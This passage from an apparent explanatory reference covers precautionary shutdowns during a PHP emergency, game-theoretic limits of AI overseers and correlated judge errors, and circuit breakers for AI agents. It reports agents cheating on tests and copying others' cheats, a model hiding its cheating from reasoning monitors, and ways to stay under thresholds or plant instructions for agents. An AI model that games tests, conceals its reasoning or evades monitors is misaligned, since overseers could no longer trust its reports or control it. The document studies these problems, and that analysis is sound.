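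The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, switched off several systems until it could patch them safely. As a result, some readers could not open parts of Wikipedia, according to another Alion summary. EconoTimes' *Wikipedia Outage Reports Top 3,000 During Wikimedia Security Work* (2026) reports 3,195 complaints from US users at 15:35 UTC, although the foundation did not link these to its security work. The foundation marked the work as complete at 00:30 UTC on 22 October.

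The BBC also limited access. Its pages for *Doctor Who* and *The Traitors* were among those that stopped loading on 21 October. BBC journalists could not confirm that day that PHP was the reason, but McElroy reported the next day that the broadcaster was among the organisations taking precautions.

For some volunteers the interruption lasted much longer than an afternoon. Wikimedia hosts hundreds of small programs that volunteers wrote to help edit its sites, and it turned them all off. Magnus Manske, who maintains many of these tools, writes in *Pretty Hefty Price* (2026) that the ones using PHP could come back only if they worked with PHP 8, the current generation. Several of his did not, so he used an AI model to help rewrite them in another language. SELFHTML, a German reference site about web design, ran on PHP 7.0, which the emergency release did not patch. The site went offline and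 returned only after a major upgrade, according to Langner (2026) in *SELFHTML-Wiki*.

None of this set off a chain reaction like the one in the flash crash, when each trading firm that left the market made it riskier for the others to stay. A website that closes for the day does not make other websites easier to hack, so sites closed only where official advice or people's own worries prompted it.

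### Weighing the precaution

No mass attack came in the weeks when people were watching for one. By the morning of 26 October, a Dutch laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempts to exploit the flaws from over 600 addresses, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Asked, in effect, whether attackers could now break into servers reliably and at will, Jake Knott of the security company watchTowr answered with "a firm 'No'". Another company, Palo Alto Networks, withdrew its claim that an attack on a European government agency had involved the flaws.

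Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. There may have been few break-ins partly because so many operators patched or closed their sites, but attackers also struggled against servers that nobody had protected. Adel Karimi, who works on security at the AI company Perplexity, recorded 35 successful break-ins on unpatched decoys, but he had set them up to be unusually easy targets. On a busy server, other visitors' requests tend to interfere with the attack.

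The security company Dream reported that an attacker, apparently Chinese and using AI, had taken full control of 25 servers, including some in an environment linked to the US government. Another company, Trail of Bits, built but did not release an attack method that its chief executive, Dan Guido, described as "production-grade" and effective against ordinary servers. If a criminal group had built such a method a few days earlier, October would have gone very differently.

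A rough calculation helps separate the good closures from the doubtful ones. Suppose a break-in harms a site and its users as much as 1,000 hours offline. Closing for ten hours is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a break-in by more than one percentage point, and closing for five days if it lowers it by more than 12 points. In hindsight, the average site's risk was well below one percentage point. Even if attackers compromised 100 times as many servers as Dream found, and only a million were vulnerable, the average server's risk was a quarter of a percentage point.

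Operators could not know this on 21 October. They had heard that hackers might need only seconds to use the flaws, that somebody had already tried, and that no patch existed yet. Some also ran sites with more at risk than the average one. A government department that holds many personal records attracts more skilled attackers than a fan page does, and a break-in there might do far more harm than 1,000 hours offline. For sites like that, closing until the patch was installed seems to have been a sound decision, though it probably turned out to be unnecessary. Closing a page that stores nothing private is harder to defend, unless the page shares a server with something that does.

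Readers bore most of the harm from the closures and had no say in them, and nobody seems to have measured the total. Operators have a reason to close their sites too readily, since they rarely have to compensate a reader who can't open an article for an afternoon. But a hacker who controls a website can also use it to attack visitors, and the operator doesn't bear all of that harm either, which gives operators a reason to keep their sites open too long. So it isn't obvious that operators left to themselves would close their sites too often.

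Better records would have made the precaution less disruptive. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the patch and how to confirm it was installed. Don Smith of the security company Sophos told the BBC that products can rely on PHP without their owners knowing. An operator who doesn't know where the flaw is has to switch off everything. Manske's tools written in Rust, another programming language, did not depend on PHP, but they went offline with the rest and were among the first to return. Taking them offline may still have been wise, because on shared servers an intruder who got in through one tool might have been able to reach the others.

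## AI systems that oversee other AI systems

An overseer is an AI system that checks, filters or grades the behaviour of another AI system. The safety filters that blocked requests from Hugging Face's responders are one example. Other overseers score a model's answers during training, review code written by AI agents, or monitor agents while they work. People can't read everything these models produce, so they leave much of the checking to other models.

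The AI under inspection is the attacker, though it may have no hostile aim and break a rule only because that is the easiest way to finish a task. The overseer is the defender, and users and third parties are the bystanders. If the overseer misses a violation, the inspected AI might delete a customer's files or break into someone's server. If the overseer flags something harmless, a user might lose an answer, a day's work or an account.

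Developers report both missed problems and false alarms. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a study of how training shapes Google's models, used AI graders to look for bad behaviour in responses to 50,000 user prompts. According to the study, many of the graders' flags are probably false positives.

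### The inspection game

Checking everything can take too many resources, so an overseer may check only some of the work. Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s, when governments wanted to know how often to inspect one another's weapons. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses of this research, including insurance audits and environmental monitoring.

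In the simplest version, an AI that breaks a rule gains *b* if the overseer doesn't check and loses *p* if the overseer does, because a check always catches a violation. Each check lowers the overseer's payoff by *c*, but catching a violation prevents a loss of *L*. Each side chooses without seeing the other's choice.

| | Overseer checks | Overseer does not check |
|---|---|---|
| AI complies | AI 0, overseer −*c* | AI 0, overseer 0 |
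| AI breaks the rule | AI −*p*, overseer −*c* | AI +*b*, overseer −*L* |

As long as a check costs less than the loss it prevents, no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. If the overseer always checks, the AI it oversees complies, and the checks waste money. If the overseer stops checking, the AI does better by breaking the rule, which makes checking worthwhile again. As in matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both sides to choose at random.

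Suppose an AI gains *b* by breaking a rule on a task the overseer doesn't check, loses *p* if the overseer does check, and gets nothing for complying. If the overseer checks a share *x* of tasks, breaking the rule earns the AI (1 − *x*)*b* − *xp* on average, which is zero when *x* = *b*/(*b* + *p*). Each check costs *c* and prevents a loss of *L* if the AI has broken the rule. If the AI breaks the rule on a share *v* of tasks, a check prevents an average loss of *vL*, so the overseer is indifferent between checking and not checking when *v* = *c*/*L*. With *b* = 1, *p* = 9, *c* = 1 and *L* = 100, the overseer checks 10% of tasks in equilibrium and the AI breaks the rule on 1%.

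The formula for violations includes neither the gain from breaking the rule nor the penalty. If the penalty rises from 9 to 19, the overseer checks less often, until breaking the rule is tempting again. The checking rate halves to 5%, and violations stay at 1%. Tsebelis illustrates this with drivers and traffic police in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*. He thinks people mistakenly treat the police like the weather, as a risk that doesn't react to what they do. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) calls the result a paradox that undermines deterrence policies, and argues that it disappears in an evolutionary model with a limited number of players.

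If both sides learn by trial and error, they will probably circle the equilibrium rather than settle there, like the learners in matching pennies. The 10% and 1% would then be long-run averages at best, with spells of heavy checking followed by spells of heavy rule-breaking.

### Counting the harm to innocent parties

Suppose a check on an innocent party raises a false flag with probability *f*, and each false flag does harm *h* to a bystander. An overseer whose owner ignores this harm behaves as before. If the owner counts the harm, a check breaks even when *vL* = *c* + (1 − *v*)*fh*, so the violation rate is (*c* + *fh*)/(*L* + *fh*). With *f* at 1% and *h* at 100, *fh* is 1 and the AI breaks the rule on about 2% of tasks instead of 1%.

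The table gives the equilibrium results for 100,000 tasks.

| Case | Tasks checked | False flags | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner ignores bystanders | 10,000 | 99 | 900 |
| Owner counts their harm | 10,000 | 98 | 1,782 |
| Same, with *f* halved | 10,000 | 49 | 1,343 |
| Same, with *p* raised from 9 to 19 | 5,000 | 49 | 1,881 |

Counting the harm from false flags spares one innocent party but lets through 882 more violations. The harm makes the owner less willing to check at first, so the AI breaks the rule more often, until checking is worthwhile despite the harm. The checking rate then returns to 10%, since it depends only on the AI's gain and penalty, and bystanders are hardly better off. The result was different for the mail provider choosing a filter setting because the amount of spam in that example did not depend on the filter.

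More accurate checks halve the false flags and also lower the violation rate, because each check does less harm. A larger penalty also halves the false flags, because the overseer can check less often, but it leaves the violation rate unchanged. With fewer checks and the same violation rate, slightly more violations go unnoticed.

An owner could do much better by committing to a checking rate in advance. Critics of Tsebelis's argument pointed out that his result depends on both sides choosing at the same time. If the AI knows that the overseer will always check 11% of tasks, breaking the rule earns it 0.89 − 0.99, or −0.10, so a calculating AI never breaks it. Over 100,000 tasks, the owner then pays 11,000 for checks and loses nothing to violations, compared with 10,000 for checks and 90,000 lost to violations in the table's first row. The checks would still produce about 110 false flags.

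Software can keep a commitment to check at a fixed rate more easily than a police force can, because the rate can be written into the program. But under this policy the checks never find anything, so a manager who wants to cut costs may conclude that they are unnecessary. CrowdStrike reasoned similarly when it trusted a new release because several earlier ones had caused no trouble.

### What a penalty teaches a trained model

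The AI in this game knows its gain and its penalty and compares them, but a trained model may not work that way. A penalty during training makes the model less likely to repeat whatever was penalized, which may not be the rule-breaking itself. A model's parameters usually stay fixed after release, so a penalty then has no effect unless someone retrains the model or tells it about the consequences. A model can also be mistaken about what it stands to gain, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face were.

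Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of cheats that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

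If the number of cheats rose in line with those features, every 100 cheats at the start became 126 by the end. Cheats the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it discussed openly fell only from 89 to 80. Someone judging the model by the words in its reasoning would have thought cheating had fallen by more than half.

In a comparable run without the penalty, the model kept mentioning its cheats at roughly the same rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. However, Google analysed runs it already had, and other differences between them could have contributed. The result also comes from a single small run at one company. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

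If a check in the inspection game catches only a share *q* of violations, the equilibrium checking rate becomes *b*/(*q*(*b* + *p*)) and the violation rate becomes *c*/(*qL*). For an overseer that reads only the reasoning and catches only the cheats mentioned there, a fall in *q* from 88.8% to 63.6% raises checks from 11.3% to 15.7% of tasks and violations from 1.1% to 1.6%. False flags rise by about 40% along with the checks, so the overseer's weaker evidence also harms innocent parties.

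### Cheating that spreads between agents

The game has one AI and one overseer, but many agents now work in teams and read one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments on whether cheating spreads between agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade bypassing the tests or tailoring code to them. An agent that could not complete the task was supposed to stop and explain why.

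Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated, while 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to see. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Thirty of the 68 lone agents given that sentence cheated, compared with four of the 68 team agents not given it.

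Teammates' submissions appeared in a shared file, where an automatic label marked each one as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a separate experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents also saw a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

Vaid also replaced the automatic label with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the file cheated too, almost always after seeing it marked as rejected. In the inspection game, catching a violation prevents all of its harm, but here other agents could still see a method in the rejected code that would pass the test. Vaid suggests testing whether removing such code from the shared file would stop the spread.

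Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, especially early on. With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. After the system had accepted the cheat, a warning had much less effect, and 82% of agents still cheated.

To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Every agent saw the code of six neighbours, with no labels. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for other agents. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the cheating did not persist. The first problem ended while cheating was still rising, so we don't know where it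 would have levelled off.

The faulty test is an overseer with false positives, since it fails every correct solution. The game can include such errors. If an innocent party that is wrongly flagged gets the same penalty as a guilty one, complying no longer guarantees avoiding the penalty, and the checking rate needed for deterrence becomes *b*/(*b* + (1 − *f*)*p*), where *f* is the share of checks on innocent parties that go wrong. That rate is 10.1% when *f* is 1% and 18% when *f* is 50%. When every such check goes wrong, as with Vaid's faulty test, even checking every task gives the AI no reason to comply. The agents seem to have responded to something like this. Of those that saw six honest teammates fail the test, 14% cheated, compared with none of those that saw an empty file. False flags can therefore cause violations as well as hurt innocent people.

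Vaid's results may not apply widely, because every task was a programming problem with one bad test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Models also differed a lot. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the task. Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

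Vaid also needed an overseer. A program flagged suspicious submissions, and language models read them to confirm the cheating. In the first experiment, only 78% of the program's flags were correct, and the rest were on honest agents' submissions. After Vaid revised the program, at least 99% were correct in the next six experiments. Vaid knew exactly what cheating looked like on these tasks, which makes such accuracy much easier to reach than in ordinary use.

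### Small error rates and large numbers of people

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. An overseer that wrongly flagged 0.1% of them would affect 1.2 million people. If another 0.1% were breaking the rules and the overseer caught 90% of those, it would flag about 2.3 million people, more than half of them innocent. When so few users break the rules, even an overseer that rarely flags innocent users can be wrong about most of the people it flags.

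In early 2025 Anthropic tested classifiers, AI filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers to block help with dangerous weapons. In automated tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get round the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals in a sample of ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, an increase small enough to be chance. In January 2026 the company reported that a newer version refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, or one request in 2,000. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the rate of wrongful refusals should be lower.

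This is a large improvement, but a rate per request understates how many people a filter affects. If each user makes 20 requests a week and each request has a one in 2,000 chance of refusal, about 1% of users will be refused at least once each week. At 0.38% per request, about 7% would be. In practice, refusals are spread unevenly, so a biology teacher might be refused repeatedly while someone who asks for recipes never is. The average refusal rate can therefore be very low even when the tool is close to useless for a small profession.

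Bans are harder to judge. Anthropic reports that in the second half of 2025 it banned about 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, or about 3.3% of those appealed and 0.12% of the total. Neither percentage measures how many bans were mistaken. Many banned accounts probably belonged to spammers who opened new ones instead of appealing, and some innocent users may have given up. The people who appealed may have been more likely than others to be innocent, and reviewers may have wrongly rejected some of their appeals. If 3.3% of all bans were mistaken, that would be about 48,000 accounts.

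Human reviewers could produce a better estimate by carefully checking a random sample of bans, whether or not the users had complained. No large AI company seems to publish such an estimate.

### Overseers that share mistakes

One remedy for an unreliable overseer is to add another, which helps most when the two make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula. If two overseers wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, both accept the same false claim at a rate of

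*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are error rates, not penalties, and a correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated. If two overseers each miss 10% of violations and their errors are unrelated, 1% of violations would get past both. With a correlation of 0.36, 4.2% would. Gorbett and colleagues found about that correlation for models of the same family when they read the models' internal activity. For models of different families the correlation was 0.26, which gives 3.3%.

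That gain disappears if the overseer from the other family is a little less accurate. If it misses 15% instead of 10%, the pair misses 4.3%. The study compared 15 models from five families and found much the same. With one method of reading the models, pairs from one family wrongly agreed on 9.8% of false claims and mixed pairs on 8.9%. With another method, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. The models judged fixed statements, though, and the correlation might be stronger when one model checks another's work.

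The risk is most direct when the overseer and the AI it checks come from the same family. If both have learned the same false fact, the overseer marks the other's mistake as correct. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family mark other models' answers. It passed 71% of answers from a small Qwen model and 67% from a larger Meta model, even though the small Qwen model had scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the test (41%, against 51% for Meta's). All nine judges in the study gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in accuracy.

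An overseer from a different company can still make the same mistakes as the system it oversees. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

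In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast the answers to 568 questions, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Some of the questions may have been in the models' training data, which could have distorted the result.

More recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI judges choose the better of two responses. Ten judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21 provided as much evidence as about 3.5 independent judges (10/(1 + 9 × 0.21)). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 were each right more than 90% of the time on one set of comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided as much evidence as about 1.4 independent judges. On a set of comparisons about safety, the three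 models' majority vote was right 68% of the time, which was lower than their average accuracy of 71%.

Hossain and colleagues found evidence on one dataset, but not on another, that models from the same family make more similar errors. Adding weaker models to the three strong ones more than doubled the amount of independent evidence, but on the first set of comparisons the strong models alone still gave slightly better majority decisions. All of these studies concern questions that models find difficult. They don't measure whether an overseer would recognise that a similar model had knowingly broken a rule, which might be easier or harder.

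Developers can find some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models accept both claims, both must have made an error. This method misses cases where both models confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one. Somebody has to check a sample by hand to find those cases. Hossain and colleagues also recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure which errors the judges share.

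Shared mistakes also affect people who have done nothing wrong. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3% or so expected if the employers' choices were unrelated. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor match for the job, so not every rejection was a mistake, but an applicant whom one model underrates has little chance of being ranked more fairly by the next.

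An appeal has the same weakness if another AI decides it. Suppose two overseers each wrongly flag 1% of innocent users. If their errors are unrelated, the second will uphold about 1 in 100 of the first one's false flags. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, it will uphold about 56 in 100. A user whose false flag is upheld would have lost an appeal that looked independent, and the company would have a record of two systems agreeing that the ban was right.

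## Whether circuit breakers carry over to AI oversight

If one overseer is likely to repeat another's mistakes, a company may prefer to stop its AI agents altogether until people have looked at what happened. US stock exchanges have had a rule for stopping everyone since 1988, and several researchers want something similar for AI agents. (The term "circuit breaker" also names an unrelated training technique, which cuts off harmful output inside a model.)

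A market circuit breaker relies on four conditions. Exchanges measure trouble with a public number, such as the fall in the S&P 500. One authority can halt all trading. Most people can safely wait during the halt, and everyone knows how trading will restart.

| Condition | Share trading | Email | Network defence | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public signal of trouble | Yes, a price index | Partly; each provider sees only its own complaints | Weak; alerts are private and often false | None agreed |
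| One authority that can stop everyone | Yes, within a country | No | Only inside one organisation | Only inside one company or platform |
| Safe to halt | Usually, for minutes | Usually, for hours | Rarely; the attacker carries on | Depends on the task |
| Agreed way to restart | Yes, an auction | Yes; servers resend waiting mail | Each organisation decides | None across companies |

Email is easy to pause because a server that can't deliver a message normally keeps trying for days. A provider could refuse all incoming mail for an hour and lose very little. But it rarely needs to, since one delivered spam message doesn't set off others. Network defence and AI agents need a circuit breaker more than email does, but they meet fewer of the conditions for one.

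### Two proposals for graduated breakers

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) suggests that human-level AI might first emerge from a network of specialised agents that buy one another's services. It proposes keeping such agents in a controlled market, separated from the open internet, with circuit breakers built in.

Their breakers would respond when transactions between agents rise rapidly, one group takes an abnormal share of resources, or agents create new tools unusually fast. The first steps are local: the market could charge certain agents more for each transaction or limit how many requests they can make. The last step is to pause all non-essential agent activity. The system would refer the problem for analysis, and full operation would resume once someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

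Separate controls deal with sudden gains in ability. If an agent creates new agents very quickly, or agents' scores on standard tests jump, the market would quarantine the agents responsible and cap their resources. In an emergency, its operators could also switch off tools that let agents modify themselves.

The paper gives no numerical thresholds and reports no experiments. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures still need developing. They are hopeful about the general approach because outsiders can observe and regulate transactions between agents more easily than the reasoning inside a single model.

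The Gradient Institute, a research organisation, studied similar controls with funding from the Australian government. Its report, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), sorts them by who governs the agents.

An organisation that runs every agent in a system can stop them all, but only if the order reaches agents that other agents have started. Otherwise, shutting down a supervising agent can leave its subagents running unsupervised. Reid and colleagues suggest passing the shutdown signal down the chain and giving each agent a time limit in case the signal fails. They also suggest saving the agents' state at intervals so that operators can restore the last version known to be good.

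When several organisations share a platform, the platform could slow or pause agents that use up a common resource or all make the same move. Suppose thousands of shopping agents notice the same cheap electricity tariff. They all switch to it, the supplier raises its price, and they all switch away. Reid and colleagues would add a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and its action, which they expect to reduce such swings.

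A delay gives people time to step in, but it could also make the swings worse. If agents choose the cheapest supplier today and the switch happens tomorrow, the price may have changed by then. The website filter described at the start of this reference had the same problem when it kept correcting errors from a second earlier.

On the open internet, where agents share no rules, an organisation can limit only its own agents. It can cap how fast they act, how much they consume and how often they use tools. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that choosing these limits is difficult.

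### Choosing a threshold

A share index is useful because it summarises what thousands of traders are doing. The signals that Tomašev and colleagues propose are harder to interpret. Transactions between agents might surge in an emergency, but also on a busy shopping day or after the release of a better model.

Even a very accurate signal would cause many false halts if checked often enough. Suppose a monitor checks a network of agents every minute and wrongly detects an emergency once in 100,000 checks. It would make about 526,000 checks a year and stop the network by mistake about five times. If a real emergency happened every two years, more than nine in ten halts would be false. By comparison, the US market-wide breaker halted trading on only five days between 1988 and 2020.

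Exchanges also had decades of daily prices to help them choose thresholds, and they still had to change the thresholds several times. AI companies have no comparable record. Reid and colleagues note that data on agents' failures are scarce, partly because companies worry about their reputations.

A capable agent can also stay just below a fixed threshold, for example by spreading a burst of transactions over a longer period. Both groups of researchers therefore want to hide the triggers from the agents, and Tomašev and colleagues would also keep changing them. Outsiders can work out a hidden rule that never changes, as they can with spam filters. If each test halves the remaining range, ten tests can find one threshold among 1,000 possible values.

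Hidden triggers might also weaken the magnet effect, because nobody can rush to act before a threshold they can't see. But they make it harder for honest users to plan for halts. Outsiders also can't easily check whether a platform applied its rule fairly, which matters if the platform runs agents that compete with the ones it stopped.

### When only the defender stops

A market halt stops buyers and sellers together, because both need the exchange to trade. But if a company pauses its automated defence, the attacker carries on.

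Pausing the attacker would be better, but the victim usually can't do that. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI could have stopped the agents, though its staff had let an earlier run of the same test continue after an alert.

A victim can stop both sides by shutting down the targeted service, as many website operators did during the PHP emergency in October 2026. This protects the data, but users lose the service.

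The controlled market that Tomašev and colleagues propose would be more like an exchange, because its agents could deal with one another only through it. A halt would stop both attackers and defenders, as long as both were inside. However, the researchers point out that such a market is valuable only if it affects the outside world, and that every connection to the outside is also a way for harm to escape. Companies may also prefer to run their agents elsewhere if safety checks make the agents slower and more expensive.

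Developers also have to choose what happens when an overseer stops working. The system can "fail open", which lets the AI carry on unchecked, or "fail closed", which makes it wait. Suppose a harmful action costs $100 on average, and delaying a harmless one costs 50 cents. Waiting is then cheaper if more than about one action in 200 is harmful.

The usual rate of harmful actions may be far below that, but it is a poor guide to the rate during a failure, because attackers who learn that the overseer has stopped will hurry to act while it is down. If the system fails closed instead, anyone who wants to disrupt it has a reason to make the overseer fail.

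### Halts that an attacker triggers

Many websites lock an account after several wrong passwords. This stops an attacker from guessing, but it also lets anyone lock out the owner by typing wrong passwords. A breaker for AI agents could be abused in the same way on a larger scale. Someone might trip it to stop a rival's sales agents on the busiest day of the year, or to halt a company's security agents just before breaking in.

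Deliberately tripping a market circuit breaker would be expensive, because pushing the S&P 500 down by 7% would take an enormous amount of selling, probably at a heavy loss. A surge in agent activity may be much easier to fake. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, an average of nearly 90 each. A few people with that many agents could easily falsely trip a breaker that counted agents or their messages.

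An attacker could also use other people's agents. Another study of Moltbook recorded 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for any agent that read them. If enough agents obeyed such a post at once, the breaker would correctly detect a real surge, but the attacker would have chosen when it happened.

One defence is to tie every agent to a verified owner and, during a surge, slow down only the agents of the owners responsible. A person who floods the platform then mostly obstructs their own agents. Tomašev and colleagues would also require a deposit before an agent takes on high-stakes work, and the owner would lose that deposit if the agent behaved maliciously. Neither measure helps much against planted instructions, because the agents that cause the surge belong to innocent people.

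Central controls are also a target. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people or a group of agents could capture them, then disable them or use them as a weapon.

### People who depend on the agents

Telstra, an Australian phone company, has tested agents that detect faults in its network and move critical applications to working equipment. If a circuit breaker stopped those agents during an outage, Telstra's customers might be without service for longer.

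The full pause that Tomašev and colleagues describe would spare essential activity, but somebody would have to decide in advance what counts as essential. Every operator would have a reason to seek an exemption for its own agents. Attackers would have a reason to take over exempt agents, because those agents would keep running during the pause.

Backups make a halt less harmful. In her June 2026 speech, Breeden asked whether banks needed a way to take over one another's basic functions during a disruption, citing Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme, which began in 2022. She was discussing cyberattacks, but the same idea applies to a company that has handed a job to AI agents. Its backup might be a simpler program, or staff who still know how to do the work. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving some decisions for people, partly to preserve those skills.

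Restarting an AI agent can be harder than stopping it. On an exchange, a trade has either happened or not, so a reopening auction can begin with a clean list of orders. But an AI agent might stop after charging a customer for a flight and before booking the seat. If it starts again from the beginning, it may charge the customer twice.

Work also piles up during a halt. Suppose a group of agents receives 1,000 tasks a minute and can finish 1,200. After a 15-minute halt, 15,000 tasks are waiting, and clearing them takes 75 minutes. During that time the agents work 20% faster than usual, which could trigger the breaker again. Exchange-traded funds had a similar problem in August 2015, when a rule about reopening prices may have caused further halts. Restarting the agents in stages, as CrowdStrike now releases its updates, would reduce the surge but make some users wait longer.

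A market halt also has a known length. The restart rule that Tomašev and colleagues propose would keep a halt in place until someone had explained the problem, which could take days. An open-ended halt could strengthen the magnet effect or drive people to move their work elsewhere.

### Agents in many companies and countries

Reid and colleagues find no organisation that could stop a failure from spreading across platforms. Exchanges have common trading halts, and software registry operators know how to withdraw a bad release. But nobody has brought AI platform operators together to agree on joint halts, or on how to reverse changes across registries that different companies run.

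If an operator stopped everyone and turned out to be wrong, customers who lost business might sue, and it is also unclear what legal protection the operator would have. If it did nothing, much of the harm might fall on people who were not its customers. The operator therefore has a reason to wait too long.

A halt on one platform may send agents to another, just as share orders moved elsewhere in 2010 when only New York slowed trading. Agents could move between countries in the same way, so Tomašev and colleagues call for common international standards that leave no safe havens. Breeden also warned that the effects of new AI capabilities can cross borders through shared technology and global institutions.

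Some companies could stop many agents without waiting for an international agreement. A company that runs a popular model on its own servers could cut off every agent that uses it. Payment networks could act more selectively. Reid and colleagues describe Mastercard's Agent Pay, which started in Australia in January 2026 and lets shops and banks recognise purchases made by an AI agent. In principle, Mastercard could pause those purchases while letting people keep using their own cards.

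These companies don't control every agent, though. Some run on open-weight models, and an agent can do a lot of damage without buying anything. A model provider that cut off all its customers at once could also cause an outage as disruptive as CrowdStrike's.

### Duties that already bind trading firms

Financial regulators can halt whole markets, but they also require individual firms to control their own trading programs. Knight Capital's failure in August 2012 illustrates why. meelod recounts in *Useful Is Not Governable* that automated emails identified an error involving the firm's faulty order router, but nobody treated them as alerts. A competitor, Getco, had bought the firm by December, according to WatersTechnology's *Reg AT*.

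The main US duty comes from Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC set out in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). It requires brokers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that give their customers direct access, to have controls that limit their financial exposure, such as preset credit limits.

The rule requires brokers to avoid endangering other market participants or the stability of the financial system, as well as themselves, according to *Market Access*, guidance from FINRA, the body that supervises US brokers. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* explains that firms test their controls periodically and that the chief executive certifies them every year based on those tests.

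A broker can't freely hand these controls to the customer whose trading they are meant to limit. National Law Review reports SEC staff guidance that a broker may give control of specific safeguards to a client that is also a broker, but only if that client is better placed to run them and is not trading for its own account. AI companies face no such separation when they test their own models and decide for themselves whether to stop.

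An EU regulation known as RTS 6 requires trading firms to have a "kill function" that can immediately cancel their unfilled orders on every trading venue they use. Firms must also be able to identify which program, and which trader or client, was responsible for each order. Many companies that use AI agents would find this kind of tracing difficult, especially when agents start other agents or share an account.

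These duties avoid two of the problems with a system-wide breaker. A firm doesn't need a public signal of danger to enforce a credit limit, and it doesn't need anyone else's permission to cancel its own orders. The duties also work when regulators can't count the people involved. In Advisor Perspectives' *I Built an AI Trading Platform in Six Days. That’s Terrifying* (2026), a hobbyist argues that people who build their own AI traders have no compliance departments, capital requirements or circuit breakers. That may be true, but if they trade US shares, their orders still have to pass through a broker with such duties. Prediction markets, where the article says these tools are being tried out first, may offer less protection.

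Binding rules don't guarantee good controls, as Knight's case showed. In 2025 the UK regulator reviewed firms that trade by algorithm and found outdated policies, unclear accountability and too little testing, according to the CFA Institute, an association for investment professionals.

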